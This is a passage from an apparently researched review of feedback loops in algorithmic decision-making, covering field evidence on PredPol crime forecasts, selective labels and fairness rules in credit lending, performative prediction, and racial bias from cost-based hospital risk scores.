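In all of these simulations, patrols can discover crimes but can't prevent them. That assumption may determine whether the feedback is positive or negative. If a patrol deters more crimes than it discovers, the area's recorded crime falls, the next forecast is lower, and officers move elsewhere.

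## Crime forecasts: evidence from police departments

The simulations assume that officers go where the forecast sends them, that they discover more crime there than they prevent, and that the new records are used in later forecasts. Field studies have tested some of these assumptions, mostly in American departments that used PredPol (renamed Geolitica in 2021).

### Where PredPol's forecasts fell

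Lum and Isaac had to generate their own forecasts for Oakland because the company did not release real ones. In 2021 The Markup, an American news organisation that investigates technology, analysed actual PredPol forecasts that the website Gizmodo had found on an unprotected cloud server. Its reporters kept only the forecasts for American police agencies with at least six months of data, which left 5.9 million predictions for 38 cities and counties, made between February 2018 and January 2021.

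They matched each prediction to a census block group, an area with roughly 600 to 3,000 residents, and ranked the block groups in each jurisdiction by their number of predictions. They then compared the population of the top 5% with that of the whole jurisdiction.

| Group | Jurisdictions (of 38) where the group's share was higher in the most-targeted areas than overall |
|---|---|
| Black or Latino residents | 32 |
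| Black residents | 25 |
| Latino residents | 21 |
| White residents | 8 |
| Households earning under $45,000 | 27 |
| Households earning over $200,000 | 8 |

The pattern was widespread but weak. The median correlation between an area's number of predictions and its share of Black residents was 0.16, on a scale from −1 to 1. For White residents, it was −0.26. Some jurisdictions went against the trend, partly because predictions for shopping-centre car parks counted towards the affluent neighbourhoods around them.

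A feedback loop could produce this pattern, but so could a higher rate of reported crime in poorer areas. The reporters could not check whether the predicted crimes occurred. They also added up each area's predictions over the whole period, so the totals don't show whether targeting became more concentrated over time.

Brian MacDonald, the company's chief executive, called the data erroneous and incomplete. He said that one department had set up too many shifts, which duplicated predictions, and that the files of at least 20 departments included test reports generated after those departments had stopped using the software. The reporters had already removed predictions dated outside each department's use of PredPol, and they kept the duplicates because the department had received them. MacDonald responded to the racial pattern by saying that the software has no demographic data and that areas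 got more patrol boxes because their residents reported more crime.

The Markup describes a 2018 study, led by one of PredPol's founders, which estimated that the software would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much police patrol as white residents. The study proposed a modified algorithm that reduced the disparity but was somewhat less accurate. MacDonald said PredPol did not adopt it because it would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

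### Whether officers followed the forecasts

PredPol could log when officers entered a prediction box and how long they stayed. The Markup asked for these logs, but only two departments supplied any. Portage, Michigan, sent logs for two days out of nearly three years. Records from Plainfield, New Jersey, showed officers responding to fewer than 2% of predictions, although the department may not have logged every visit. In Los Angeles, the police commission's inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute at most locations and more than an hour at some.

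Other departments barely used the forecasts for patrol. Police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, never passed them on to individual officers, and the sheriff's office in Boone County, Indiana, consulted them only for a general picture of crime. Even heavily skewed forecasts can't start a feedback loop in departments like these.

Compliance was much better in an experiment in Pittsburgh that did not use PredPol. Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, worked with the city's police for a year. Each week their models selected 36 small areas for extra patrols. The researchers split each police zone in half and alternated the extra patrols between the halves, so high-risk areas in the half not receiving them served as a comparison. The selected areas averaged 12.9 proactive patrols a week, compared with 1.9 in the comparison areas.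 Officers spent about 36 minutes a day in each selected area, short of the 45-minute target but far more than chance visits would give.

### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

PredPol's developers were better placed than most to study what officers do with a forecast, because they had randomised the forecasts. Between 2011 and 2013, Mohler and colleagues ran a trial in three Los Angeles police divisions in which the software and a human crime analyst each drew a daily map of 20 boxes at risk of burglary or car crime. Officers received one of the two maps at random and were not told whether the software or the analyst had made it.

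*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compares the two kinds of day using arrest records from that trial. Brantingham and Mohler were founders of PredPol. The paper's counts, adjusted for an unequal number of days in North Hollywood, give the following shares of arrests among Black, Latino and white people.

| Division | Map used | Black share of all arrests | Arrests inside the boxes | Black share of arrests inside the boxes |
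|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | Analyst | 12% | 33 | 6% |
| Foothill | Algorithm | 11% | 61 | 15% |
| North Hollywood | Analyst | 15% | 34 | 26% |
| North Hollywood | Algorithm | 15% | 57 | 26% |
| Southwest | Analyst | 66% | 102 | 70% |
| Southwest | Algorithm | 67% | 208 | 76% |

Across whole divisions, the ethnic mix of arrests was almost identical on the two kinds of day, and the total number of arrests did not differ statistically significantly. Inside the boxes, the algorithm's map roughly doubled arrests. The ethnic mix there did not differ significantly either. But the counts are small, so the rise in the Black share of arrests in Foothill and Southwest could be chance, or a real change that the trial was too small to detect reliably.

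Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests to better forecasting. The algorithm's boxes contained about two to three times as many reported crimes as the analysts' boxes, and arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower in Foothill. This explanation is plausible, but reported crime is a problematic measure for detecting feedback because, if patrols themselves add crimes to the record, dividing arrests by recorded crimes understates their effect.

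The null result is also limited because the trial compared the algorithm's patrol maps with maps made by analysts, who used the same department's crime records and their own experience of the area. If those records overstated crime in Black neighbourhoods, both maps could send officers there, and arrests would be equally skewed whichever map was used. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not show whether arrests are systemically biased. It also leaves out stops and searches that did not end in arrest.

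The trial also could not detect a bias that built up over months. Each division switched at random between algorithm days and analyst days, and both maps drew on records from all earlier days, so any skew that the algorithm's patrols added to the records would have been available to the analysts too. Detecting a slow feedback loop would require separate places that each used one method throughout and kept their own records.

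In the divisions and for the crimes the trial covered, switching from analysts to software did not noticeably change the ethnic mix of arrests. This finding is narrow, but it matters to a police chief choosing between the two methods.

### Recorded crime inside the boxes

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) examines how patrol boxes affect the places they cover by comparing boxes that officers received with similar boxes that the software generated but officers never saw. The study covers an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people, where PredPol selected 24 boxes per district for each shift.

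On 20 November 2019 the department added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes used to produce its daytime map. Officers began receiving the new map, but the software kept generating the old one in the background. Officers had therefore received the old map's boxes before the change, but did not receive many of those generated afterwards. Jabri compared crime in the two sets of boxes, adjusting for each box's usual level of crime, its recent crimes and the boxes on the new map. This is a quasi-experiment, a study that uses an outside change in place of random assignment.

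Sending a box to officers reduced serious property and violent crime there by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, compared with an average of 9.3. The reduction was larger when the eight surrounding boxes were included, so the crime did not simply move to those boxes. A second method, which compared boxes just above and just below the software's cut-off, also found a reduction, but of 5 incidents per 1,000, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

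Some kinds of record rose rather than fell. Calls about gunshots rose by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, which is roughly their average level. Traffic incidents rose by 0.8, compared with an average of 1.7, but the evidence for this was weak. Officers have to be present to discover most traffic offences. As Jabri (2021) concluded in an earlier version of the paper, the direction of the feedback depends on which crimes the forecast uses.

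The forecast in this jurisdiction used records of gunshot calls, burglaries and thefts, so patrols raised some of its inputs and lowered others. If every record had counted equally, the net effect would have been about 2.5 fewer records per 1,000 boxes, which would lower a box's later score. The forecast did not use traffic incidents. A department that did use them would be adding a type of record that patrols seem to increase.

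The effect on arrests differed by race. Jabri estimated that, without a patrol box, officers would have made 0.41 arrests of white people and 0.99 arrests of Black people for serious violent crime per 1,000 boxes. Delivering the box reduced arrests of white people by 0.34 and arrests of Black people by 0.08, which widened the disparity. The statistical evidence for this difference was weak inside the boxes (p = 0.085) but stronger when the surrounding boxes were included (p = 0.019). For traffic incidents, the disparity came from additional arrests of Black people. There was no clear disparity for property crime.

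These findings are compatible with the Los Angeles trial, because patrol boxes may widen racial disparities in arrests whether an algorithm or an analyst chooses them. If so, a trial that compares the two would find no difference.

Jabri's study has an important gap, because the jurisdiction kept no data on where its patrol cars went. The main evidence that officers visited the boxes is indirect and comes from a rise in gunshot calls. Officers may hear shots themselves, or residents may be more willing to call when police are near. The comparison also assumes that nothing else changed the risk in these boxes around November 2019. A senior police official told Jabri that the timing was random.

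### Deterrence and discovery

The Pittsburgh experiment supports the finding on deterrence, and it did measure patrols. Fitzpatrick and colleagues counted 24 fewer serious violent crimes in the patrolled areas than in the comparison areas, a 25% reduction. Foot patrols accounted for the effect, while car patrols made no detectable difference.

Officers also made only four arrests during more than 24,000 patrols and the half-hour after each one. Two were for minor drug offences that officers saw, and the other two followed emergency calls about domestic disturbances. In the urn model of Ensign and colleagues, an officer who visits an area discovers crime at its true rate. Arrests understate discovery, since officers can record an offence without arresting anyone, but the gap between the model and the arrest count is large. Department policy explains some of it, because Pittsburgh told its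 officers to talk to residents and avoid zero-tolerance enforcement. A department that used the same forecasts to make many stops could produce many more records.

Evidence from other cities is more mixed. In 11 departments that gave The Markup arrest records, arrest rates in predicted areas were the same on days with and without a prediction. This suggests the forecasts had little immediate effect on arrests there. In a Philadelphia experiment, marked police cars reduced property crime by 31%, but that was only three fewer crimes over three months in three patrolled areas, and violent crime did not change.

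Deterrence can also introduce error, because the records then understate how dangerous a patrolled place would be without patrols. Once the forecast sends officers elsewhere, crime may return. Fitzpatrick and colleagues note that a patrol's deterrent effect typically lasts only an hour or two after officers leave. Patrols would then cycle between places, whereas in the urn model they concentrate more and more in one place.

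### The defence that victims supplied the data

PredPol's developers argue that their system avoids the feedback loop because it relies on crimes that the public reports. Brantingham and colleagues concede that reported crime might still create a loop, but say the loop would reinforce patrols where residents ask for help. This is a reasonable defence of the Los Angeles trial, which targeted burglary and car crime.

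It applies less well to how some customers used the product. Piscataway, New Jersey, received nearly 9,600 predictions for drug-related offences, as well as predictions for drink-driving and traffic. MacDonald told The Markup that the company advised departments not to include offences that lack a clear victim and leave room for officers' discretion, but that departments made their own decisions. Lum and Isaac's critics had objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime, but it did for at least some departments.

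Victims' reports can also be skewed. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) points out that a crime enters the data only if someone reports it and the police record it. In its example from Kensington, middle-class residents were more likely to report crimes and have the police accept their complaints. Police tended to reject reports from the white working class, and racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes.

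Suppose two areas each have 100 burglaries, but residents report 70 in one and 50 in the other. If police use a forecast based on these reports to assign patrols proportionally, the first area gets 58% of patrols when it should get half. This bias stays the same from one forecast to the next unless patrols change people's willingness to report crime. Jabri's evidence on gunshot calls tentatively suggests that they might.

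The direction of the bias is also uncertain. Under-reporting in poor or minority neighbourhoods would leave them with too few patrols, whereas PredPol is usually criticised for sending them too many. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (2023) used America's national survey of crime victims and found that the chance of a crime being reported varied, often substantially, with its characteristics. Victims were somewhat less likely to report white offenders than Black ones, which would slightly over-represent Black offenders in police data, but the difference was not statistically significant. A national survey can't show how reporting differs between the neighbourhoods of one city, which a department would need to know to correct its map.

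Practitioners still consider the issue unresolved. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists feedback loops among the risks of hotspot mapping and warns that limiting a system to reported crime does not remove differences in reporting habits.

### Use and evidence in 2026

Many departments have dropped the early products. Of the 13 agencies that responded to The Markup in 2021, 11 said they no longer used PredPol, and Los Angeles had abandoned it in 2020. According to a July 2026 assessment by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, the company SoundThinking has taken over Geolitica's clients and now includes prediction in a wider set of police software.

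Police still forecast crime, but less visibly than before. At a June 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the law professor Andrew Ferguson said that predictive analytics are now commonly embedded in everyday policing systems. Several speakers noted that the term "predictive policing" has fallen out of use. In Britain, West Midlands Police has a model for predicting knife crime. The European Union bans some predictions of crime by individuals, but the ban doesn't cover predictions about places.

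There is still little evidence that the forecasts reduce crime. At the workshop, Youngsub Lee of University College London presented a review of 161 studies, of which 155 only tested predictions against past data. The other six were randomised field tests, which found anything from no effect to moderate reductions in crime. Only three measured whether crime had moved elsewhere. The R Street Institute mistakenly says all six did, but its advice to "adopt with caution" fits the evidence. The institute also cites a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no meaningful drop in property crime, and an analysis of about 23,600 predictions for Plainfield that almost never matched a reported crime.

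Jerry Ratcliffe, who worked on the Philadelphia experiment, argued at the workshop that critics should compare forecasts with what police already do, since sergeants have always sent extra officers to places they thought were dangerous. That comparison is a fair way to decide whether to buy the software, but it doesn't show whether the software has a feedback loop, because the sergeants' method may have one too.

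### From new records to the next forecast

In the best-documented cases, new records did go back into the models. The Los Angeles software refitted its formula every day, and Pittsburgh's models received new crime reports and emergency calls every week. But none of these studies measured how patrols changed later forecasts by adding or preventing records.

Jabri's estimates suggest that the effect on most places would have been small. Over the roughly nine months of the study, 83% of the boxes that appeared on the old map were on it for 30 or fewer day shifts. At 3 fewer crimes per 1,000 boxes per shift, 30 deliveries would remove about 0.09 crimes from a box's record. Only about 6% of boxes appeared more than 100 times, and 100 deliveries would remove only 0.3 crimes. Feedback could matter more where officers stay longer, make many stops, or return to the same few boxes for years.

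The field evidence is strongest for the effect of patrols on serious reported crime, where patrols seem to deter more crime than they uncover. There is good evidence that officers follow forecasts in Pittsburgh but almost none in Plainfield, and the evidence that patrols add records of traffic offences is only suggestive. The claim that skew grows over many rounds still rests on simulations, including the 2026 Baltimore study by Semsar and colleagues. Researchers could test it directly with data like Jabri's by comparing how often delivered and undelivered boxes reappear on the map in the following months.

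## Loans: how lending decisions change borrowers and their data

Lenders use credit scores and similar models to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay, and they approve people whose estimate is high enough. These decisions affect later data in two ways. A lender finds out whether someone repays only if it approves the loan, so its records contain no outcomes for the people it rejected. A loan also changes the borrower's credit score, which rises with repayment and falls with default. In the classification by Pagan and colleagues, the missing outcomes create a model loop and the changed scores create a feature loop.

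### Outcomes the lender never observes

Lenders see repayment outcomes only for the people they lend to, a problem called selective labels, so they are more likely to discover that they were too optimistic about a group than too pessimistic. Suppose a lender breaks even when 80% of borrowers repay (all figures in this example are invented). If it believes that 85% of a group will repay and only 70% do, it lends, loses money and lowers its estimate. If it believes 70% and the truth is 85%, it lends to nobody in the group and never collects the evidence that would prove it wrong, so its excessive pessimism can last indefinitely. The gain of this error is exactly 1, meaning that it neither grows nor shrinks, as in the urn model of patrols that record only the crimes officers discover.

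Lenders can lack repayment data for most of their applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines applications to LendingClub, an American online lender, from 2012. The data include 53,367 loans that borrowers had either repaid or defaulted on, and 337,277 rejected applications. For the rejected applications, 86% of the total, the data don't show whether the applicant would have repaid. LendingClub required a credit score of at least 660 that year. About 181,000 applications were below that score, and none led to a loan, so a model trained on these records can only extrapolate when it predicts repayment for people with lower scores.

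Competition between lenders doesn't necessarily give a bank the repayment data it lacks on applicants it rejected. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (2025) models a market with a mainstream bank and a subprime bank that charges higher interest. Each bank observes repayment only on its own loans, so if the mainstream bank rejects a group, it doesn't learn whether the group's members reliably repay the subprime bank.

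A milder problem arises when lenders have only a little data on a group. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked the credit reports of 50 million Americans to property and demographic records. A widely used credit score predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others. The comparison used AUC, a measure of how well a score separates people who default from people who don't. Fitting a separate model to each group barely narrowed the difference. About half of the difference came from the contents of the credit files; some people, for example, had "thin" files with few loans or a short history.

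A noisy score can lead to unequal approvals even though it is not systematically too low. A lender that can't rely on an individual's score gives more weight to the average for similar applicants. If that average is below the cut-off, even good borrowers struggle to show they are above it. Using a model of the mortgage market, Blattner and Nelson estimated that equally precise scores would cut the gaps in approval rates by about half.

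They suggest the term "credit score hysteresis" for the resulting loop, in which people who can't get credit now have thinner credit files later. Their data show the difference in precision, but they did not measure whether it grows from one round of lending to the next.

### What a loan does to a credit score

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled how lending changes borrowers. Each applicant has a credit score *x* and a probability ρ(*x*) of repaying. The lender approves everyone above a cut-off, which may differ between groups. The expected change in a borrower's score is

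Δ(*x*) = *gain* × ρ(*x*) − *loss* × (1 − ρ(*x*)),

where the gain follows repayment and the loss follows default. People who are refused a loan keep their old score.

Liu and colleagues set the gain in credit score for repaying a loan at 75 points and the loss for defaulting at 150, so the expected change is 225ρ − 150, where ρ is the probability of repayment. The expected change is zero when ρ is two thirds. When ρ is 0.6, a loan lowers the borrower's score by 15 points on average, and when ρ is 0.8, it raises the score by 30. Individual results differ widely from these averages. Out of five borrowers with a ρ of 0.8, on average four gain 75 points and one loses 150.

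The lender has a break-even point too. If a default costs it four times as much as a repaid loan earns, it breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.8. It therefore rejects people between two thirds and 0.8, whom a loan would help on average, but it also rejects everyone whom a loan would harm on average. Liu and colleagues proved that a lender that only maximises profit never lowers a group's average score if the lender's break-even point is higher than the borrowers'.

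The lender approves the safest applicants first, and the effect on a whole group depends on how far down the list the lender goes. For example, a group of 100 people might include 10 with a 0.9 probability of repaying, 10 with 0.8, and 20 each with 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4.

| Share of the group approved | Lowest repayment probability approved | Average score change across the group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | +5.25 |
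| 20% | 0.8 | +8.25 |
| 40% | 0.7 | +9.75 |
| 60% | 0.6 | +6.75 |
| 80% | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| 100% | 0.4 | −12.75 |

Liu and colleagues call this relationship the outcome curve. It rises while the next borrower's chance of repaying is above two-thirds, then falls. The group improves at approval rates where the curve is above zero, stagnates where it crosses zero (78% in this example), and declines at higher rates.

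### When equal approval rates help and when they harm

Demographic parity, a common fairness rule, requires a lender to approve the same share of each group. Without the rule, a lender that breaks even at 0.8 would approve 20% of the group in the table, and the group's average score would rise by 8.25 points. If the rule raises the approval rate to 40%, the average rises by 9.75 points. At 60% the gain is smaller than it would be without the rule, and at 80% the average falls.

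The lender chooses whichever common approval rate earns the most from both groups together. Suppose its next loans would go to people with a 0.5 probability of repaying in the disadvantaged group and 0.9 in the advantaged group. If a repaid loan earns one unit and a default costs four, the lender loses an average of 1.5 units on each extra loan to the disadvantaged group and earns an average of 0.5 on each extra loan to the advantaged group. When the disadvantaged group makes up half of all applicants, raising the common rate loses money. When it makes up a tenth, the lender earns an average of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.3 units per extra loan, so it raises the rate. A disadvantaged group is therefore most likely to receive loans its members can't repay when it is a small minority.

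Liu and colleagues tested equal approval rates on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with the Black group weighted at 18% of the population and the white group at 82%. The rule lowered the Black group's average score when a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, but not when it cost ten times what a repaid loan earned. At the higher cost, the average did not fall because the lender needed a 91% chance of repayment to break even and was more cautious with everyone.

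They also tried equality of opportunity, a rule that equalises approval rates only among people who would repay. It did not lower the Black group's average score at either cost, but they proved that it can harm a disadvantaged group in other circumstances.

The experiment used real scores and default rates but assumed the effects of lending. It also covered only one round of lending decisions, so the lender never used the changed scores.

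The harmful result also depends on the lender estimating repayment accurately. If the lender underestimates how often a disadvantaged group repays, as can happen with selective labels, it already lends the group too little. Liu and colleagues showed that equal approval rates then help in a wider range of cases. They propose a rule that raises the group's average score as far as possible within a fixed limit on lost profit. In the table, this would mean approving at most 40%. The rule requires a good estimate of how loans affect scores, which is harder to obtain than an approval rate.

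Results can change over several rounds. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) simulated repeated lending with nearly the same data. Equal approval rates temporarily harmed the advantaged group but eventually left both groups better off. However, in the simulation, both groups' repayment probabilities had the same distribution shape, which is a strong simplification.

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses a version of Liu and colleagues' model to show that fairer lending may also benefit the lender later. Lending to someone just below the lender's break-even point causes a small expected loss. If the borrower repays, their score rises and they return as a profitable customer. If they default, the lender can refuse them next time at no further cost. Lending to slightly riskier people can therefore reduce later losses.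 In a test on the 2003 credit data, a lender that gave fairness only a small weight could have increased that weight and reduced its later losses, become fairer, or both, without worsening either.

The paper also warns that a lender's gain is not evidence that borrowers benefited. If the lender's costs depend on how accurately it classifies everyone, including the people it rejects, it can gain when scores fall, because someone whose score has dropped well below the cut-off is easier to classify than someone close to it.

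### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Lenders also update their models, so data shaped by one model is used to train the next. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of this process in *Performative Prediction*. The theory also covers predictions that affect the outcome they predict, as when a borrower judged to be risky is charged a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

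The goal in ordinary machine learning is to find the model with the lowest error on a fixed distribution of data. In performative prediction, people act on a model's predictions and this changes the data, so a model with parameters θ has its own distribution, D(θ). The best model can then mean a stable one or an optimal one. A stable model has the lowest error on the data that it produces itself, so retraining on that data returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest error when every model is judged on the data that it would produce.

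Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which can also represent loans. Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another would repay if predictions had no effect. The model predicts repayment rates of 50 + θ and 50 − θ per cent, and the lender offers better terms to the group with the higher prediction. As a result, the real rates become 50 ± (10 + 0.25θ). Retraining then follows the rule

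next θ = 10 + 0.25 × present θ.

This is the simple loop equation with a gain of 0.25. Starting from zero, θ goes to 10, 12.5 and 13.1, and settles at 10 / (1 − 0.25), or 13.3. The stable model predicts repayment rates of 63.3% and 36.7%, and both predictions come true.

The optimal model has a θ of 20. It predicts rates of 70% and 30%, while the real rates are 65% and 35%. Despite this exaggeration, its average squared error is slightly lower than the stable model's (0.230 compared with 0.232), because the exaggerated predictions drive the two groups further apart and make their outcomes easier to predict. In general, if μ is half the original gap between the groups and ε is the strength of the feedback, the stable value of θ is μ / (1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ / (1 − 2ε).

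For more complicated models, Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, the most that the distribution can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. Gamma (γ) measures how sharply the error rises as the parameters move away from their best values, so a larger γ means that the same change in the data moves the retrained model less. Beta (β) is the most that the slope of the error can change when the data change by one unit. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so this ratio is an upper limit on the gain. The proof also requires the error measure to be suitably smooth.

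Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is always 0 if the model predicts one half or more, and 1 if it predicts less, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Loan decisions can create similar jumps, because an applicant just above a cut-off gets the whole loan and one just below gets nothing. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes later proofs of convergence for several decision-makers that retrain at the same time, which is closer to the situation of competing lenders.

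Convergence doesn't imply fairness, because the theorem concerns only prediction error. In the two-group example, the gap in repayment grows from 20 points to 26.7 as retraining converges. The stable model predicts that gap perfectly, so an audit comparing its predictions with outcomes would find nothing wrong, even though the predictions caused a quarter of the gap.

### Retraining only on approved borrowers

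The convergence theorem also assumes that the developer observes everyone's outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining can go badly wrong when the developer observes only approved applicants' outcomes, even if lending changes nobody's behaviour.

In their example, every applicant would repay. A tenth of them have a high value on some feature, and the rest have a low value. The model has one adjustable number, zero or higher, that sets how much a high value helps an applicant and a low value hurts. If the lender saw everyone's outcomes, retraining would set this number to zero, and the model would treat all applicants alike. But if the number starts even slightly above zero, the lender approves only applicants with the high value. They all repay, which seems to confirm that the feature matters, and retraining pushes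 the number to its maximum. The other 90% then get the worst rating the model can produce.

Their remedy uses what the lender knows about rejected applicants, including their credit scores. If repayment probability changes only gradually with the credit score, the outcomes of approved applicants put upper and lower limits on the repayment probability of rejected applicants with similar scores. The method trains the model against a cautious, nearly worst-case estimate within those limits. The researchers proved that the resulting model stays within a bounded distance of the stable model that full data would produce.

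In a simulation of 400 rounds of lending, with 100,000 applicants in each, this method came closest to that stable model. A method that reused records from earlier rounds did about as well as one that used only the latest approved applicants, so more data of the same kind helped little. But the remedy requires the lender to know how quickly repayment probability changes with the score, and a lender with a strict cut-off can't learn this from approved applicants alone. In one test, the researchers estimated this rate from a small set of applicants whom the simulated lender had approved at random.

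### Exploratory lending

Lenders can also obtain the missing outcomes directly by approving some applicants whom the model would reject. This exploratory lending addresses a weakness also found in hiring models that rarely select unfamiliar candidates.

The lender in the earlier example believes 70% of a group will repay, but the true figure is 85%. If it lends to 200 randomly chosen members, about 170 will repay. The margin of error is about five percentage points, small enough to show that the lender's belief was wrong. With only 20 loans, the margin would be about 16 points, and the result could easily mislead the lender.

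If a default again costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the trial makes a profit equal to the earnings on 50 repaid loans. If the lender's pessimism had been justified, the trial would have made a loss equal to the earnings on 100 repaid loans. A lender that cares only about this year's profit may refuse to take that risk, even if the information would be valuable for many years.

Borrowers also bear some of the risk. Under Liu and colleagues' assumptions, a loan to someone with a 70% chance of repaying raises their score by 7.5 points on average, but 60 of 200 such borrowers would default and lose 150 points each. At a 50% chance, the average borrower loses 37.5 points. Lenders could reduce the harm by limiting exploratory loans to people just below the cut-off or by offering smaller loans, but they would then learn less about people further down or about larger debts.

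Some real lending has had a similar effect without being designed as an experiment. American banks lend more shortly before examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that encourages them to serve their local communities. Blattner and Nelson used these temporary increases to estimate how likely applicants near the approval cutoff were to default.

*Invisible Primes* studied an online lending platform that used alternative data beyond the usual credit records. Its applicants would have been 70% more likely to be rejected under a traditional model. The people who benefited most from the alternative data had low credit scores and short credit histories but seldom defaulted, and getting a loan improved their later economic outcomes. This is good evidence that traditional scores can be too pessimistic about some people. But the platform did not approve borrowers at random, so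 their results are weak evidence about the people it turned down.

A cheaper approach is reject inference, in which the lender guesses how rejected applicants would have behaved and adds the guesses to its training data. Kozodoi (2024) found in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that this has only modest potential. Correcting how a lender evaluates its model worked better, and using the corrected evaluation to choose approval rates raised estimated profit by about 8%.

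### Outside data and differences between borrowers

The simple model of selective labels assumes that a lender learns only from its own loans, but many lenders also use credit bureaus, which collect repayment records from other companies. Blattner and Nelson measured the risk of rejected mortgage applicants from their other debts, such as car loans. Among approved applicants, defaults on these debts were highly correlated with mortgage defaults. A lender could use such records to discover that it was rejecting good borrowers. However, the records can't help with people whom every lender refuses, who are also the most likely to have thin files.

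Lenders have also begun to use other kinds of information. *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* (Blumenstock, Chioda and colleagues, 2026) finds that purchases through a delivery app could predict the creditworthiness of a Mexican online lender's customers who had no credit history. *Fintech Lending and Cashless Payments* (Ghosh, Vallée and Zeng, 2026) finds that small businesses in India that relied more on digital payments were more likely to get loans and, even after adjusting for credit scores, less likely to default.

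These data make prediction easier, but they don't show whether people who were refused loans would have repaid them. A lender still has to learn how app purchases relate to repayment from people who received loans. The data may also create a new gap, since a shop whose customers pay in cash has no digital record to offer. So far the effect on access to credit seems limited. Blumenstock and colleagues note that online lenders still lend mainly to people with a credit history, and slides for the same study by Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2025) report "no substantial expansion of credit to those traditionally excluded".

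The delayed-impact model has a different weakness, because it gives every borrower the same gain for repaying and the same loss for defaulting. A borrower's break-even probability of repayment is *loss* / (*gain* + *loss*). Someone who would gain 30 points from repaying and lose 150 from defaulting needs a probability of 83%, while someone who would gain or lose 75 needs only 50%. The model also assumes that a rejection leaves the score unchanged. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a rejection may lower it slightly, which would make approval a little more attractive by comparison.

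Evidence from online lending suggests that the effects of loans vary. The borrowers in *Invisible Primes* were better off after receiving loans. But Di Maggio and Yao found in *Fintech Borrowers* that people who borrowed from online lenders defaulted more often than neighbours with the same characteristics who borrowed from traditional institutions. Their credit became cheaper only briefly, because within a few months their debts grew faster than other borrowers' debts. A lender that relied on one average break-even point could therefore harm some borrowers and turn away others whom a loan would help.

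## Hospitals: how risk predictions change treatment and later records

Hospitals use risk predictions to decide who gets extra nursing, an early dose of a drug or a scarce machine. These decisions affect patients' outcomes, which enter the records that developers use to check and retrain their models. Unlike a lender, which never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, a hospital usually records how an untreated patient fared, but it can't record how the same patient would have fared with the treatment.

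### Predicting cost in place of illness

Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, these algorithms assess about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used, with records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

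The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

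The bias came from the algorithm's target. The algorithm did not use race, but it predicted a patient's medical costs for the coming year as a proxy for need. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less. They had less surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including transport, work commitments, discrimination by doctors and low trust in medicine. Black patients' costs were lower because they had less access to ordinary care, and using cost as a proxy for need then reduced their access to extra help as well.

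To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year being predicted, which aren't available when an algorithm makes its prediction. In a more practical test, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's own data, each to predict a different outcome.

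| Target of the model | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. That group then accounted for more of the illness but less of the cost. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers had the algorithm predict a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

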